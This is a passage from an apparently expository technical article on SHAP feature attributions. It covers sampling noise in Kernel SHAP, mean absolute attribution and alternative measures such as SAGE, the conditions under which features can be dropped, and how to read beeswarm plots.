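Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured this noise by estimating the SHAP values for one prediction of a person's income 250 times. The estimates varied, but their average was very close to the true values. For a modified version of the method, they proved that the errors become normally distributed as the number of sets grows and that their variance falls in inverse proportion to that number. *Shapley Values* (2025) confirmed this rate for the original method. Halving the standard deviation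 therefore takes four times as many sets. Covert and Lee also reduced the noise without extra model runs by pairing each set with its complement, the features it leaves out.

Precise estimates for a whole dataset take a lot of computation. For a kidney disease dataset with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues required a standard deviation below 1% of the tenth-largest feature's impact. They calculated that sampling methods would need almost two days of processor time for the attributions in their experiments, and more than three years for interaction values. These figures assume a single background sample. With 100, each set of features would need 100 model runs instead of one.

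### How noise inflates the mean absolute attribution

Random errors in individual attributions might seem harmless in a global summary, because positive and negative errors cancel in an average. They do not cancel in a mean absolute attribution, which ignores signs. Suppose the model ignores a feature, so its true attribution is zero for every sample, but each estimate has a normally distributed error e with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The expected absolute value is

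E|e| = 2 ∫₀^∞ e × exp(−e²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) de = s × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8·s

Explaining more samples makes the average settle more closely on 0.8·s. It never brings the average nearer to zero.

The bias is smaller for features with larger attributions, because an error rarely changes the sign of a large number. The table below shows the same calculation for features whose true attribution has a constant size, with all values in multiples of s.

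| True mean absolute attribution | Expected estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 3.00 |

The top of an importance ranking may therefore be reliable while the bottom is mostly noise. A feature the model ignores is hard to distinguish from one with a true value of 0.5·s. The order can reverse if some attributions are noisier than others. For example, an ignored feature with s = 0.05 has an expected estimate of 0.04, which places it above a feature with a true value of 0.03 and very little noise.

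Running Kernel SHAP twice with different random sets gives a measure of s, the standard deviation of its sampling error, because the difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of √2·s. Covert and Lee's method can also estimate the uncertainty during a single run and stop once it is small enough. Tree SHAP samples no sets, so it has no sampling error of this kind, and it gives exactly zero to any feature that no tree uses.

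### Choosing the sample sizes

The number of model runs in Kernel SHAP is roughly the number of explained samples times the number of sets per sample times the number of background samples. For example, explaining 1,000 samples with 2,000 sets and 100 background samples takes 200 million runs. The three numbers control different errors, so increasing one doesn't make up for another being too small.

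The number of sets determines s, and therefore how much false importance ignored features get. If 1,000 sets give an ignored feature a mean absolute attribution of 0.04, reducing that value to 0.004 takes 100,000 sets.

The number of explained samples determines how well the average represents the population. If a feature's attributions are normally distributed around zero, the standard error of their mean absolute value is about 7.6% of that mean with 100 randomly chosen samples and 2.4% with 1,000. Beyond 1,000 samples, using extra model runs to evaluate more sets is often better than explaining more samples, unless the analyst wants to study a rare group.

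Using few background samples can also inflate the averages. In a linear model with independent features, an attribution is proportional to the difference between the feature's value and its background average. With R randomly chosen background samples, the variance of that difference is (1 + 1/R) times the variance of the feature. For normally distributed features, this multiplies the expected mean absolute attribution by √(1 + 1/R), an increase of 41% for one background sample and 0.5% for 100. The inflation varies between features. For example, if the only background sample is a very tall person of average weight, height will look more important than it should. A feature that the model ignores still gets zero, because swapping its value never changes the output.

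These figures apply to background samples chosen at random. Nadel and Wettenstein found that the popular `shap` package used only the first 100 rows of a larger background dataset, without warning. If the file is sorted by age, those rows could all describe young people, and every attribution would compare a patient only with young people.

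## Average attribution size as a measure of feature importance

An attribution table can hold more than a million entries, so analysts usually begin by reducing each column to one number. The standard choice is the mean absolute attribution, the average size of a feature's attributions ignoring sign:

Iᵢ = (1/n) Σ |φᵢ(x)|

where n is the number of explained samples and the sum runs over all of them. In their 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues ranked features by the sum without dividing by n, which gives the same order. The score has the unit of the model's output, and analysts often show it as a bar chart with the largest bar at the top. In the running example x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, the attributions of feature 1 are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so its mean absolute attribution is 1. Feature 2 also scores 1.

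### Why the average ignores signs

If we averaged the attributions with their signs, every feature would score zero. To see why, suppose we explain sample A with sample B as the only background sample. Interventional SHAP starts from B's values and switches the features to A's values one at a time. If we then explain B against A and switch the features in the reverse order, we pass through the same combinations backwards, so each feature's change has the same size and the opposite sign. Every order has a reverse, so a feature's two attributions cancel.

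When the explained samples are also the background data, every pair of samples is compared in both directions, so each column of attributions averages to exactly zero, even if the features are correlated. Observational SHAP values also average to zero, because the average of v(S) over the dataset is the average prediction for any set of features S.

The average signed attribution can differ from zero if the explained samples differ from the background. For example, with the whole population as background, the average attribution for age among patients over 80 measures how much age raises that group's predicted risk. This average can be useful for describing a group, but over the whole population it would be zero however much the model relied on age.

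Averages of signed attributions do measure importance when the explained output is the probability that a classifier gives to each sample's true class. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) uses them this way. For example, a classifier might use one feature to give one of two equally common classes a probability of 0.9, and be right 90% of the time. Without the feature, each class has a probability of 0.5. The feature's attribution is therefore 0.4 for 90% of samples and −0.4 for the rest, which averages 0.32.

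The average no longer has to be zero because the explained output changes with each sample's true class. Frye and his co-authors show that these averages add up to a gain in the accuracy of labels drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities. Here that accuracy is 0.82, compared with 0.5 without the feature.

### The maximum and the variance

Other measures that ignore sign include the largest absolute attribution in a column and the column's variance. The choice of measure matters most for features with rare but large effects. Suppose a model adds the effects of two independent features. One moves every prediction up or down by 1 point. The other adds 10 points for 1% of people, so its attribution is 9.9 for them and −0.1 for everyone else.

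| Summary of the attributions | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 1 | 0.198 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.99 |
| Maximum | 1 | 9.9 |

The common feature is five times as important as the rare one by the mean, the two are almost equal by the variance, and the rare feature is ten times as important by the maximum. Lundberg and colleagues (2019) warn that a single importance number does not separate how large an effect is from how common it is. This is true of all three summaries, which is a reason to look at beeswarm plots as well.

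The maximum is the least stable of the three. It depends on one sample, which may be faulty, and it can't decrease as samples are added. The variance uses every sample but gives large attributions extra weight, because it equals the average squared attribution when the signed average is zero. In an additive model with independent features, the variances of the attributions add up to the variance of the model's output, so each feature's variance is its share of the total. When features interact, the variances generally don't add up this way. In the running example, each column has a variance of 2, but the output has a variance of 6.

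### Comparison with gain, split count and permutation

Software for tree models offered importance scores long before SHAP. Gain, which dates to 1984 work by Leo Breiman and colleagues, adds up the reduction in training error from every split on a feature. Split count is the number of splits that use the feature. Permutation importance, which involves shuffling a feature's values, was also common.

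The 2018 paper by Lundberg and colleagues compares these scores with mean absolute attributions on the fever tree and its altered version. The altered tree adds 10 points for a cough, so cough should score higher than fever. The four combinations of symptoms are still equally common, and the training labels match the outputs exactly.

In the altered tree, the labels are 0 for the two groups without a cough, 10 for people with only a cough and 90 for people with both symptoms. Predicting the average label for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1,425, which is the variance of the labels. The tree splits on cough first, which reduces the error to 800, a gain of 625. It then splits on fever, which removes the remaining 800. The table gives the same calculation for both trees.

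| Score | Original: fever | Original: cough | Altered: fever | Altered: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Permutation | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 2,050 |
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Gain and split count both rank fever above cough in the altered tree. They also change in the wrong direction, since cough's gain falls from 800 to 625 even though the altered tree depends on cough more. As in Saabas's heuristic, this happens because credit depends on the order of the splits, and the later split gets most of the credit for the interaction.

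A large ensemble can reduce this problem because its trees split on the features in different orders. If half of the trees for the altered labels split on fever first, the average gain would be 600 for fever and 825 for cough, which is the right ranking. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues noted that gain correctly measures a feature's information about the outcome in an infinite ensemble of random, fully grown trees. Real ensembles are finite, and their trees are usually built by using the best available split at each step, which biases the score.

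The 2019 paper also tests the scores on simulated data, where the features that matter are known. Each dataset has 200 independent features, and the outcome depends on only some of them, through strong three-way interactions. The team trained either a single tree or an ensemble of ten, then ranked the features by each score. If the outcome depended on 20 features, for example, they counted how many of those were among the top 20. They ran the experiment with interactions that multiply the features and again with interactions that take their minimum.

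Across 1,000 simulated datasets, mean absolute attributions recovered more of the true features on average than gain or permutation in all four settings, with P-values below 10⁻⁷. The advantage is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small, because with 1,000 datasets an average difference of only about 0.17 standard deviations gives a P-value that low.

Permutation can detect high-order interactions, so the team's suggestion that it did worse because it misses them is doubtful. For example, if a model outputs x1·x2·x3 and each feature is +1 or −1, shuffling x1 changes the sign of about half the outputs. The simulation also used only independent features. Finally, a better ranking does not by itself justify discarding the features at the bottom.

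### Effects that cancel before the average

Taking absolute values keeps attributions from cancelling across samples, but effects can still cancel within a single attribution. In the running example, the attribution of feature 1 is x1 + x1·x2, its main effect plus half of the interaction. Both terms have absolute value 1 for every sample, so their sizes add up to 2. The mean absolute attribution is only 1 because the terms cancel whenever x2 = −1.

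An interaction can even leave the scores unchanged. Replacing the coefficient 2 in the running example with c gives the model x1 + x2 + c·x1·x2, in which the attribution of feature 1 is x1·(1 + c·x2/2). For any c between 0 and 2, the size of this attribution is 1 + c/2 when x2 = 1 and 1 − c/2 when x2 = −1, which averages to 1. The bar chart for the running example is therefore identical to the one for x1 + x2, which has no interaction. The variance of the attribution does differ, since it equals 1 + c²/4.

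Hiabu and colleagues propose adding up the sizes of the components instead:

Jᵢ = E[ Σ |f_S(x_S)| / |S| ]

where the sum runs over every term of the functional decomposition that contains feature i. This score is never smaller than the mean absolute attribution, because the size of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the sizes. For the model with coefficient c it is 1 + c/2, which gives 2 for the running example.

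One of their test models is x1 + x3 + x2·x3 − 2·x2·x3·x4. The table shows both scores when the features are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Feature | Mean absolute attribution | Sum of component sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 2.17 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Features 1 and 3 look about equally important by mean absolute attribution, as Hiabu and his co-authors also found in their simulation. If importance is measured by component sizes instead, feature 3 is more than twice as important as feature 1, and feature 2 moves ahead of feature 1.

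The researchers also suggest scoring each main effect and interaction separately by its mean absolute value, E|f_S(x_S)|. In a model of bicycle rentals, these scores showed that whether a day was a working day had almost no main effect but interacted with the hour of the day. On working days, the model predicted more rentals in the morning and fewer around noon and at night.

If x1 and x2 in the running example have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the interventional main effect of feature 1 is x1 − 2ρ and its half of the interaction is x1·x2 + ρ. Its attribution is the sum, x1 + x1·x2 − ρ, so its mean absolute attribution is E|x1 + x1·x2 − ρ|. The published example has E|x1 − x1·x2 − ρ|, but the minus sign before x1·x2 contradicts the paper's own formula for SHAP values. For features equal to +1 or −1 with a correlation of 0.5, the correct value is 1.125, while the misprinted formula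 gives 1.375.

In the same case, the sum of component sizes is 2.25, partly because it counts constants that cancel in every attribution. The main effect averages −1 over the dataset and the half interaction averages +1. Subtracting each component's average first reduces the score to 1.75. Hiabu and his co-authors acknowledge that their measure still lacks a theoretical justification. It also requires computing every term that contains the feature.

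### Reliance on a feature and usefulness for accuracy

The mean absolute attribution depends on the model's outputs but not on the true outcomes, so it measures how much the model relies on a feature, whether or not that improves its predictions.

Suppose the outcome is x1 plus noise, and in a small training set the noise happened to match an irrelevant feature z. The model has learned x1 + 0.5·z, where x1 and z are independent and each equals +1 or −1. The mean absolute attribution of z is 0.5, half that of x1, even though z only adds error on new data.

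Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced a score for usefulness called SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). It replaces the expected output in the SHAP formula with the reduction in the model's average loss, a measure of its error:

v(S) = E[ loss(f_∅, Y) ] − E[ loss(f_S(X_S), Y) ]

Here Y is the true outcome, f_S is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, and f_∅ is the average prediction. The SAGE values are the Shapley values of this v, so they add up to the total reduction in loss.

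For the model with the irrelevant feature, we can calculate SAGE values on new data using squared error. With neither feature known, the model's average prediction is 0, which has a loss of 1. Knowing only x1 reduces the loss to 0, and knowing only z increases it to 1.25. With both known, the loss is 0.25. In either order, learning x1 reduces the loss by 1 and learning z increases it by 0.25, so the SAGE values are 1 for x1 and −0.25 for z.

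SAGE values depend on the data used to compute them. On the original training data, where the outcomes matched x1 + 0.5·z, the SAGE value of z would be +0.25. Analysts should therefore compute SAGE values on data that the model has not seen.

Comparing gain with SAGE also shows what went wrong in the fever example. Gain divides the reduction in error between the features using only the order of each tree's splits. SAGE averages over both orders, which gives values of 600 for fever and 825 for cough in the altered tree.

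Other measures of usefulness consider only some sets of features. Some test each feature alone, for example by its correlation with the outcome, and others remove one feature at a time from the full set. If the outcome is x1·x2 with independent features, both features score 0 when tested alone. Removing either one loses all the predictive power, so each gets full credit and the scores add up to twice the total, whereas SAGE gives each feature half of the total.

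Covert and colleagues prove that SAGE values can't be negative for a model that makes the best possible predictions, if the loss is squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. With cross-entropy, each of these values is the average information the feature adds about the outcome, given different sets of other features. These results assume that unknown features follow their distribution given the known ones. The practical algorithm draws them independently of the known ones, so the scores reflect more of how the model works and less of the information in the features.

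SAGE's algorithm samples random orders of the features and can stop once the largest standard error falls to, for example, 1% of the range of the scores. It doesn't need an accurate explanation of each data point, because SAGE averages signed values and errors in the individual estimates tend to cancel. The same errors inflate a mean absolute attribution.

### Finding faults in a deployed model

A SAGE value is also the average of local attributions, one per sample, but these explain the loss instead of the prediction. Plotting them over time can reveal when a feature stops being useful. Lundberg and colleagues made such plots in their 2019 hospital experiment, with the sign reversed, so a negative attribution means that the feature reduces the error.

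The dataset covers 147,000 procedures at two hospitals over four years, with 2,185 features known before each procedure. The team trained a model of procedure times on the first year of data and ran it on the remaining three. About two-thirds of the way through, a deliberate swap of rooms 6 and 13 began, and the loss attributions for the room 6 feature changed from negative to positive.

The swap did not show up in the overall error because the two rooms handled only a small fraction of the procedures. For example, if a faulty feature affects 2% of cases and raises their average error by 20%, the overall error rises by only 0.4%. Monitoring the inputs could also miss the fault, because swapping two equally busy rooms leaves the frequency of each label unchanged.

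The same plots revealed two real problems. One was the temporary records fault, in which a broken link left the anaesthesia type blank at one hospital and so affected the general anaesthesia feature.

The other problem was gradual. A feature for atrial fibrillation ablation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat, reduced the error at first but increased it by the end. New catheters and staffing changes had made the procedure faster, so the model's predictions were out of date. Comparing ablations early and late in the test period gave a P-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The team chose this feature after seeing its plot, but multiplying the P-value by 2,185 to allow for a search through every feature still leaves it near 10⁻¹⁵.

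The method needs true outcomes, so it works best when they arrive quickly. A hospital learns the same day how long a procedure took, but a model that predicts 20-year mortality could make errors for years before anyone could explain its loss. Any system that monitors thousands of features also needs a strict threshold for raising an alarm, since some plots will shift by chance.

### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

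Many classifiers have more than one output that an analyst could explain. A model might first calculate the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability, then convert them to a probability and perhaps to a decision, such as accepting a loan application. An increase of 1 in the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 98.2% only to 99.3%. A feature with a large effect on the log-odds can therefore have a small effect on the probability, so its importance score can depend on which output the analyst explains.

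In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) measured this with a million simulated samples and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to get the log-odds. The two features were independent and normally distributed. In log-odds, a feature with weight β and standard deviation σ has a mean absolute attribution of |β|·σ·√(2/π), so the ratio between the two features' mean absolute attributions depends only on their weights and standard deviations. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of each feature's contribution to the log-odds, and the other columns show how many times as important feature 1 is as feature 2. The average log-odds are 0.

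| Spread of features 1 and 2 | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 6.26 |
| 5 and 1 | 5.00 | 6.41 | 6.26 |
| 500 and 100 | 5.00 | 6.28 | 6.26 |

When the log-odds have a small spread, the curve that converts them to probabilities is almost straight over that range, so the scores for log-odds and probabilities agree. When the spread is very large, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, so explaining the probability is almost the same as explaining the decision.

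Kumar and Chandran use the example of a bank to explain why the feature with the larger spread gets the larger attribution for a decision. The bank accepts an application if the log-odds are at least 0. For one applicant, each feature adds 0.1 to the log-odds, so the two log-odds attributions are equal. Feature 1 has a spread of 2 and feature 2 has a spread of 0.05. Knowing only feature 1 makes acceptance almost certain, because feature 2 is unlikely to subtract more than 0.1. Knowing only feature 2 barely helps predict the decision, because feature 1 could easily outweigh it. The attributions for the decision are therefore about 0.48 for feature 1 and 0.02 for feature 2.

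Feature 1 remained more important in all of these simulations, but choosing different features can reverse the ranking. Suppose a common feature adds 0.5 to the log-odds for half of people and subtracts 0.5 for the rest, while a rare feature independently adds 5 for 10% of people. The mean absolute attributions are as follows.

| Explained output | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.50 | 0.90 |
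| Probability | 0.111 | 0.089 |

The rare feature is more important when measured in log-odds. When measured in probability, its effect is limited because it raises the average from 50% to about 99% and no probability can exceed 100%.

The outputs of the trees in a boosted classifier usually add up to log-odds, so Tree SHAP often explains log-odds by default. Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output that people use. A bank that estimates its expected losses should explain the probability of default, while one that accepts or rejects applications should explain the decision. But attributions for decisions jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations.

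## Whether a feature with a small average attribution can be dropped

A bar chart of mean absolute attributions often ends in many short bars, and analysts may want to drop the features those bars represent. A hospital, for example, could save the cost of a blood test that its model hardly uses. *φ-Table* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to sort the features by mean absolute attribution and keep the first k. According to *CLE-SH* (2024), most SHAP-based feature selection methods use this kind of ranking.

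Scientists are often more careful. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten scientific papers that use mean absolute attributions, and most use the ranking to choose features for closer study. For example, Wang and colleagues examined the top 4 of 32 features in a model of wastewater treatment. But even choosing features this way assumes that the lowest-ranked ones matter little to the model.

### When a model does not depend on a feature

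By Bhattacharjee and colleagues' definition, a feature can be discarded over a set of inputs if the other features completely determine the output. Any two inputs in the set that differ only in that feature must therefore get the same output.

Whether a feature can be dropped depends on the set of inputs considered. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the example of f = ½x1 + ½x2 with data in which x1 and x2 are always equal. Either feature can be dropped on these data, because the other alone determines the output. But if the inputs can be any pair of numbers, both features are needed, since raising x1 from 0 to 2 while x2 stays at 0 raises the output from 0 to 1.

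This definition is about the model's outputs, not its accuracy, so a model can depend on a feature that makes its predictions worse.

### Zero attributions for a feature the model uses

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a counterexample in which a dataset has two features and all its points lie on a ring. On the ring, the model's output changes with x1 even when x2 stays fixed, yet the interventional SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point on the ring. Its mean absolute attribution is therefore zero, and any ranking by that measure puts it last.

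A coarse ring of four points is small enough to check by hand. Let the data be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common, and let the model be

f = x1·(1 − 4·x2²)

The table shows its output for every combination of feature values, with the four data points in bold.

| | x1 = −1 | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 1 | 3 | **0** | −3 |
| x2 = 0 | **−1** | 0 | **1** |
| x2 = −1 | 3 | **0** | −3 |

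The output equals x1 at every data point. Feature 1 can't be dropped, because the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same x2 but different outputs.

The average prediction is 0. For the sample (1, 0), if we learn x1 = 1 first, interventional SHAP draws x2 from the data, where it is 0 half the time and 1 or −1 otherwise. The expected output is then the average of 1 and −3, which is −1, so feature 1 gets −1. If we learn x2 = 0 first, the expected output stays at 0, and learning x1 then raises it to 1, so feature 1 gets +1. Feature 1's SHAP value is the average over the two orders, which is 0.

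The same cancellation happens at (−1, 0), and at the other two points both changes are 0. Feature 2 therefore gets credit for the whole prediction at every data point, although the prediction always equals x1.

The cancellation depends on the outputs of −3 and 3 in the corners, where there are no data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their examples with linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, which works here because SHAP values are linear in the model's outputs. They maximized the difference between two outputs with the same x2 while requiring feature 1's attribution to be zero wherever there were data. The outputs elsewhere were free to vary. When they required zero attributions for every combination of feature values, they found no counterexample.

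Exact zeros of this kind are probably rare, because ordinary training does not adjust a model's outputs on inputs unlike the data to make attributions cancel. The paper does not measure how often partial cancellation lowers an important feature's rank. Raskutti and colleagues warn about similar cancellations in causal Shapley values, a related method, but do not claim that they are common. Someone could also arrange cancellations deliberately. In 2020, Slack and colleagues used a model's outputs on inputs unlike the data to make an unfair model look fair.

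### Shuffling every column

The repair is to compute attributions for the missing combinations as well. It has three steps:

1. Shuffle each column of the dataset independently, including the column of the feature in question.
2. Compute attributions for the shuffled rows, using the shuffled rows as the background data too.
3. Average the absolute attributions.

The model stays the same. Shuffling preserves the values in each column but combines them at random, so the features become independent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the result the extended distribution. Permutation importance, in contrast, shuffles only one column at a time.

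In the four-point example, a quarter of the shuffled rows fall in the corners. At (1, 1), feature 1 gets −1 if we learn it first and −3 if we learn it second, so its attribution is the average, −2. Its absolute attribution is 2 in every corner and 0 elsewhere. The mean absolute attribution of feature 1 therefore rises from 0 to 0.5, the same as feature 2's.

The method needs no changes to SHAP software. Its guarantees cover interventional SHAP and Kernel SHAP, but not path-based Tree SHAP, which uses training counts stored in the tree instead of the shuffled background.

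### Why a small average is then a guarantee

Bhattacharjee and colleagues first consider the set of all combinations of values that the features have individually in the data. They prove that a feature can be discarded over this set if and only if its SHAP value is zero at every point in the set.

To prove this, they write the SHAP value as A − B, where A is the average of the expected outputs after feature i becomes known and B is the average before. B can't depend on xᵢ. If the SHAP value is zero everywhere, A equals B, so A can't depend on xᵢ either. It remains to show that the model itself doesn't depend on xᵢ.

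One of the terms in A is the prediction itself, with a weight of 1/M, where M is the number of features. The other terms might cancel its dependence on xᵢ. The researchers use Lie algebra, a branch of mathematics that studies operations whose order matters, to show that the averaging steps can all be written as triangular matrices with only zeros and ones on the diagonal. Every diagonal entry of A is then at least 1/M, so A is invertible and no dependence on xᵢ can disappear.

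The next theorem covers small averages. Suppose the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and feature i has a mean absolute attribution of e on the shuffled data. Then there is a function g that ignores feature i and satisfies

E[ (f − g)² ] < M²·e

where the average is over the extended distribution.

The functional decomposition gives a shorter explanation of this bound. The features are independent after shuffling, so the variances of the terms add up. Averaging feature i out of the model deletes every term that contains it, and the squared error is the sum of the deleted terms' variances. The attribution adds up the same terms, each divided by its number of features, |S|. Its mean square is therefore

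E[φᵢ²] = Σ Var(f_S) / |S|² ≥ (1/M²) Σ Var(f_S)

so the squared error is at most M² times the mean squared attribution. No attribution is larger than 1 in size when the outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the mean squared attribution is at most e. The factor M² allows for the worst case, in which the feature acts only through an interaction of all M features and receives just 1/M of it.

For Kernel SHAP, which estimates attributions by regression, the bound becomes M²·(e + η), where η is the difference between the computed average and the value it would approach with unlimited data. The proof requires only that this limit combines the same expected outputs with suitable weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasize that the result doesn't depend on how well Kernel SHAP approximates SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee had already proved that the regression gives exact SHAP values when it includes every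 set of features, so this is less of an advantage than it seems. An analyst still has to estimate η, which includes the sampling error.

### How strong the bound is

If outputs lie between 0 and 1, a constant prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25 without using any features. The bound is therefore informative only if M²·e is below 0.25.

| Number of features | Largest e for a bound below 0.25 | Largest e for a typical error of 0.05 |
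|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.000625 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
| 79 | 0.00004 | 0.0000004 |

The last column uses a squared error of 0.0025, the square of 0.05. If a model with 79 features predicts the probability of death, a feature meets even the weaker requirement only if it moves predictions by at most 0.004 percentage points on average. Sampling noise can make it impossible to get averages this small. With 10 features, even a feature that the model ignores is likely to pass only if Kernel SHAP's errors have a standard deviation of about 0.003 or less.

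The four-point model shows how loose the bound can be. Rescaling its outputs to run from 0 to 1 reduces the mean absolute attribution of feature 1 on the shuffled data to 0.083. The bound is then 0.33, which is uninformative. The actual squared error from averaging out feature 1 is 0.069.

Using the mean squared attribution directly gives a bound of 0.11 for the same model. The improvement is larger when attributions are small. For example, if a model has 10 features and every attribution for one of them has size 0.01, the published bound is 1 and the bound using the mean squared attribution is 0.01.

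One can also replace M with the largest number of features that interact at once. An ensemble of trees of depth 3 has no interaction among more than three features, so the factor is 9 even if the dataset has hundreds of features. The factor is 1 for an additive model.

### What the bound means for real data

The guarantee limits only the average error over shuffled rows, many of which may describe people who could not exist. If only 1% of the shuffled rows resemble real people, a mean squared error of 0.0025 on the shuffled data could mean a mean squared error of 0.25 on the real data, because all of the error could fall on that 1%.

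If no combination of values is more than R times as common in the real data as in the shuffled data, the squared error on the real data is at most R times the bound. In the four-point example, R is 2. For ten yes-or-no features that are always equal and are "yes" half the time, R is 512. If two continuous features are exact copies, R is infinite and the theorem gives no bound on the error on the real data.

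A large average does not show that a feature is needed, either. With the same four data points, the model x1·x2² outputs 0 for every real sample, so both features can be dropped without changing any output on the data. But feature 1 still has an attribution of 0.25 at (1, 0), because SHAP also evaluates the model in the corners, where there are no real samples.

Analysts usually want to drop several features at once. On the shuffled data, the squared error from averaging out a group of features is at most the sum of their separate errors. This bound can fail on real data. If x1 and x2 are always equal, an analyst can drop either one from the model ½x1 + ½x2, but not both.

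A more direct check is to average a feature out and measure the error on real samples. For each sample, the check replaces the feature's value with values from other samples, averages the outputs and compares the average with the original prediction. If the mean squared error is small, the feature can be dropped with only that error, with no factor of M². In the four-point example, replacing x1 gives an average output of 0 at every data point and a mean squared error of 0.5, which shows that the model uses feature 1. A large error doesn't prove that the feature is needed, because the averages include impossible combinations of feature values and a different replacement function might give a smaller error.

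### Other selection methods and the evidence so far

Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating features, and write that "there exist other better methods for doing so". They offer their modification to people who already use SHAP this way. Their paper has no experiments on real datasets, and nobody appears to have replied to it directly or tested the modification independently since.

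*Powershap* (2022) uses a random feature to set a cutoff in the ranking. It adds a feature of random numbers to the data, trains a model and computes every feature's mean absolute attribution. It repeats this with new random numbers and different subsets of the data, then keeps the features whose averages are reliably above that of the random feature. This threshold accounts for noise, but it doesn't solve the ring problem, because a feature whose attributions cancel to zero would still rank below the random one.

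Shapley values can also give credit to features that aren't needed. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome. X1 doesn't make predictions more accurate once X3 is known, but it does when X3 is unknown, so a Shapley value for accuracy, such as SAGE, gives X1 a positive score. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that nonzero scores for irrelevant features undermine the use of Shapley values in feature selection.

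Tests of feature selection with global Shapley scores are also scarce. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024) found only limited evidence that selection by SAGE or by Shapley effects, which divide up the variance of the output, picks the right features. They found no evidence on whether the selected features stay the same when the data change slightly.

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison, does not fill this gap. It tested 15 selection methods on 71 real datasets, training five kinds of model on the selected features. The best combinations of accuracy and speed came from the importance scores of a random forest, a single decision tree, and the F-test, which scores each feature separately by its relationship with the outcome. The F-test also ranked highest for choosing similar features when the data were resampled and for rejecting added noise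 features.

The F-test did well even though it would miss both features if the outcome were x1·x2 and the features were independent with averages of zero. Such pure interactions may be uncommon in these datasets. None of the 15 methods uses SHAP values, so the benchmark does not show whether ranking by mean absolute attribution would do better or worse than the F-test, which takes much less computation.

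## Beeswarm summary plots

A feature that slightly affects everyone's prediction can have the same mean absolute attribution as one that greatly affects the predictions for a few people. A beeswarm plot shows the individual attributions behind the average. Lundberg and colleagues designed it as an alternative to the usual feature importance charts.

### Building the plot

The plot takes five steps to build from an attribution table:

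1. Give each feature its own horizontal row, with one attribution axis for all rows.
2. Draw one dot per sample in each row, at the feature's attribution for that sample. Dots to the right of zero raised the prediction, and dots to the left lowered it.
3. Where dots would land on top of each other, pile them up vertically.
4. Colour each dot by the feature's value in that sample, usually from blue for low values to red for high ones.
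5. Sort the rows by mean absolute attribution, with the largest at the top.

In the running example x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, the attributions of feature 1 are 2 and 0 when x1 = 1, and 0 and −2 when x1 = −1. Its row therefore has a red dot at 2, a blue dot at −2, and one dot of each colour stacked at 0. The row for feature 2 looks the same.

Dots in a row sit at different heights only to make room for each other. A thick part of a row contains many samples, but equally thick parts of two rows can contain different numbers of samples if the software scales each row's piles to fit the same height.

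The sorting rule affects which features a reader notices. A plot with 79 rows is hard to read, so analysts often draw only the top 10 or 20 features. A feature with a very large effect on 1% of people can have a small average absolute attribution and be left out, even though showing such features is a main reason for drawing the plot. Sorting by the largest absolute attribution would keep it, but that order is less stable.

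### Colours, missing values and categories

The colours depend on how the software maps values to the scale. Suppose one person in a dataset earns $10 million and everyone else earns less than $100,000. If the scale runs from the lowest income to the highest, everyone else is almost the same shade of blue, which hides any pattern among them. Running the scale from the 5th to the 95th percentile makes the pattern visible, but gives the person earning $10 million the same red as everyone else above the 95th percentile. Either way, the colours are relative to the dataset, so in a clinic for people with high blood pressure, a blue dot could still represent a reading of 150 mmHg.

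Missing values cannot be placed on the colour scale. Lundberg and colleagues could train their mortality model on data with gaps because XGBoost can send samples with a missing value down one branch of a split. A person who never had a blood test still gets an attribution for it, and that attribution can be large if doctors order the test only for patients they are worried about. A neutral colour such as grey keeps these dots visible. If the software leaves them out, the row no longer shows all the attributions in its average. If the analyst fills the gaps with typical values before training, the dots get ordinary colours and readers cannot tell them from real measurements.

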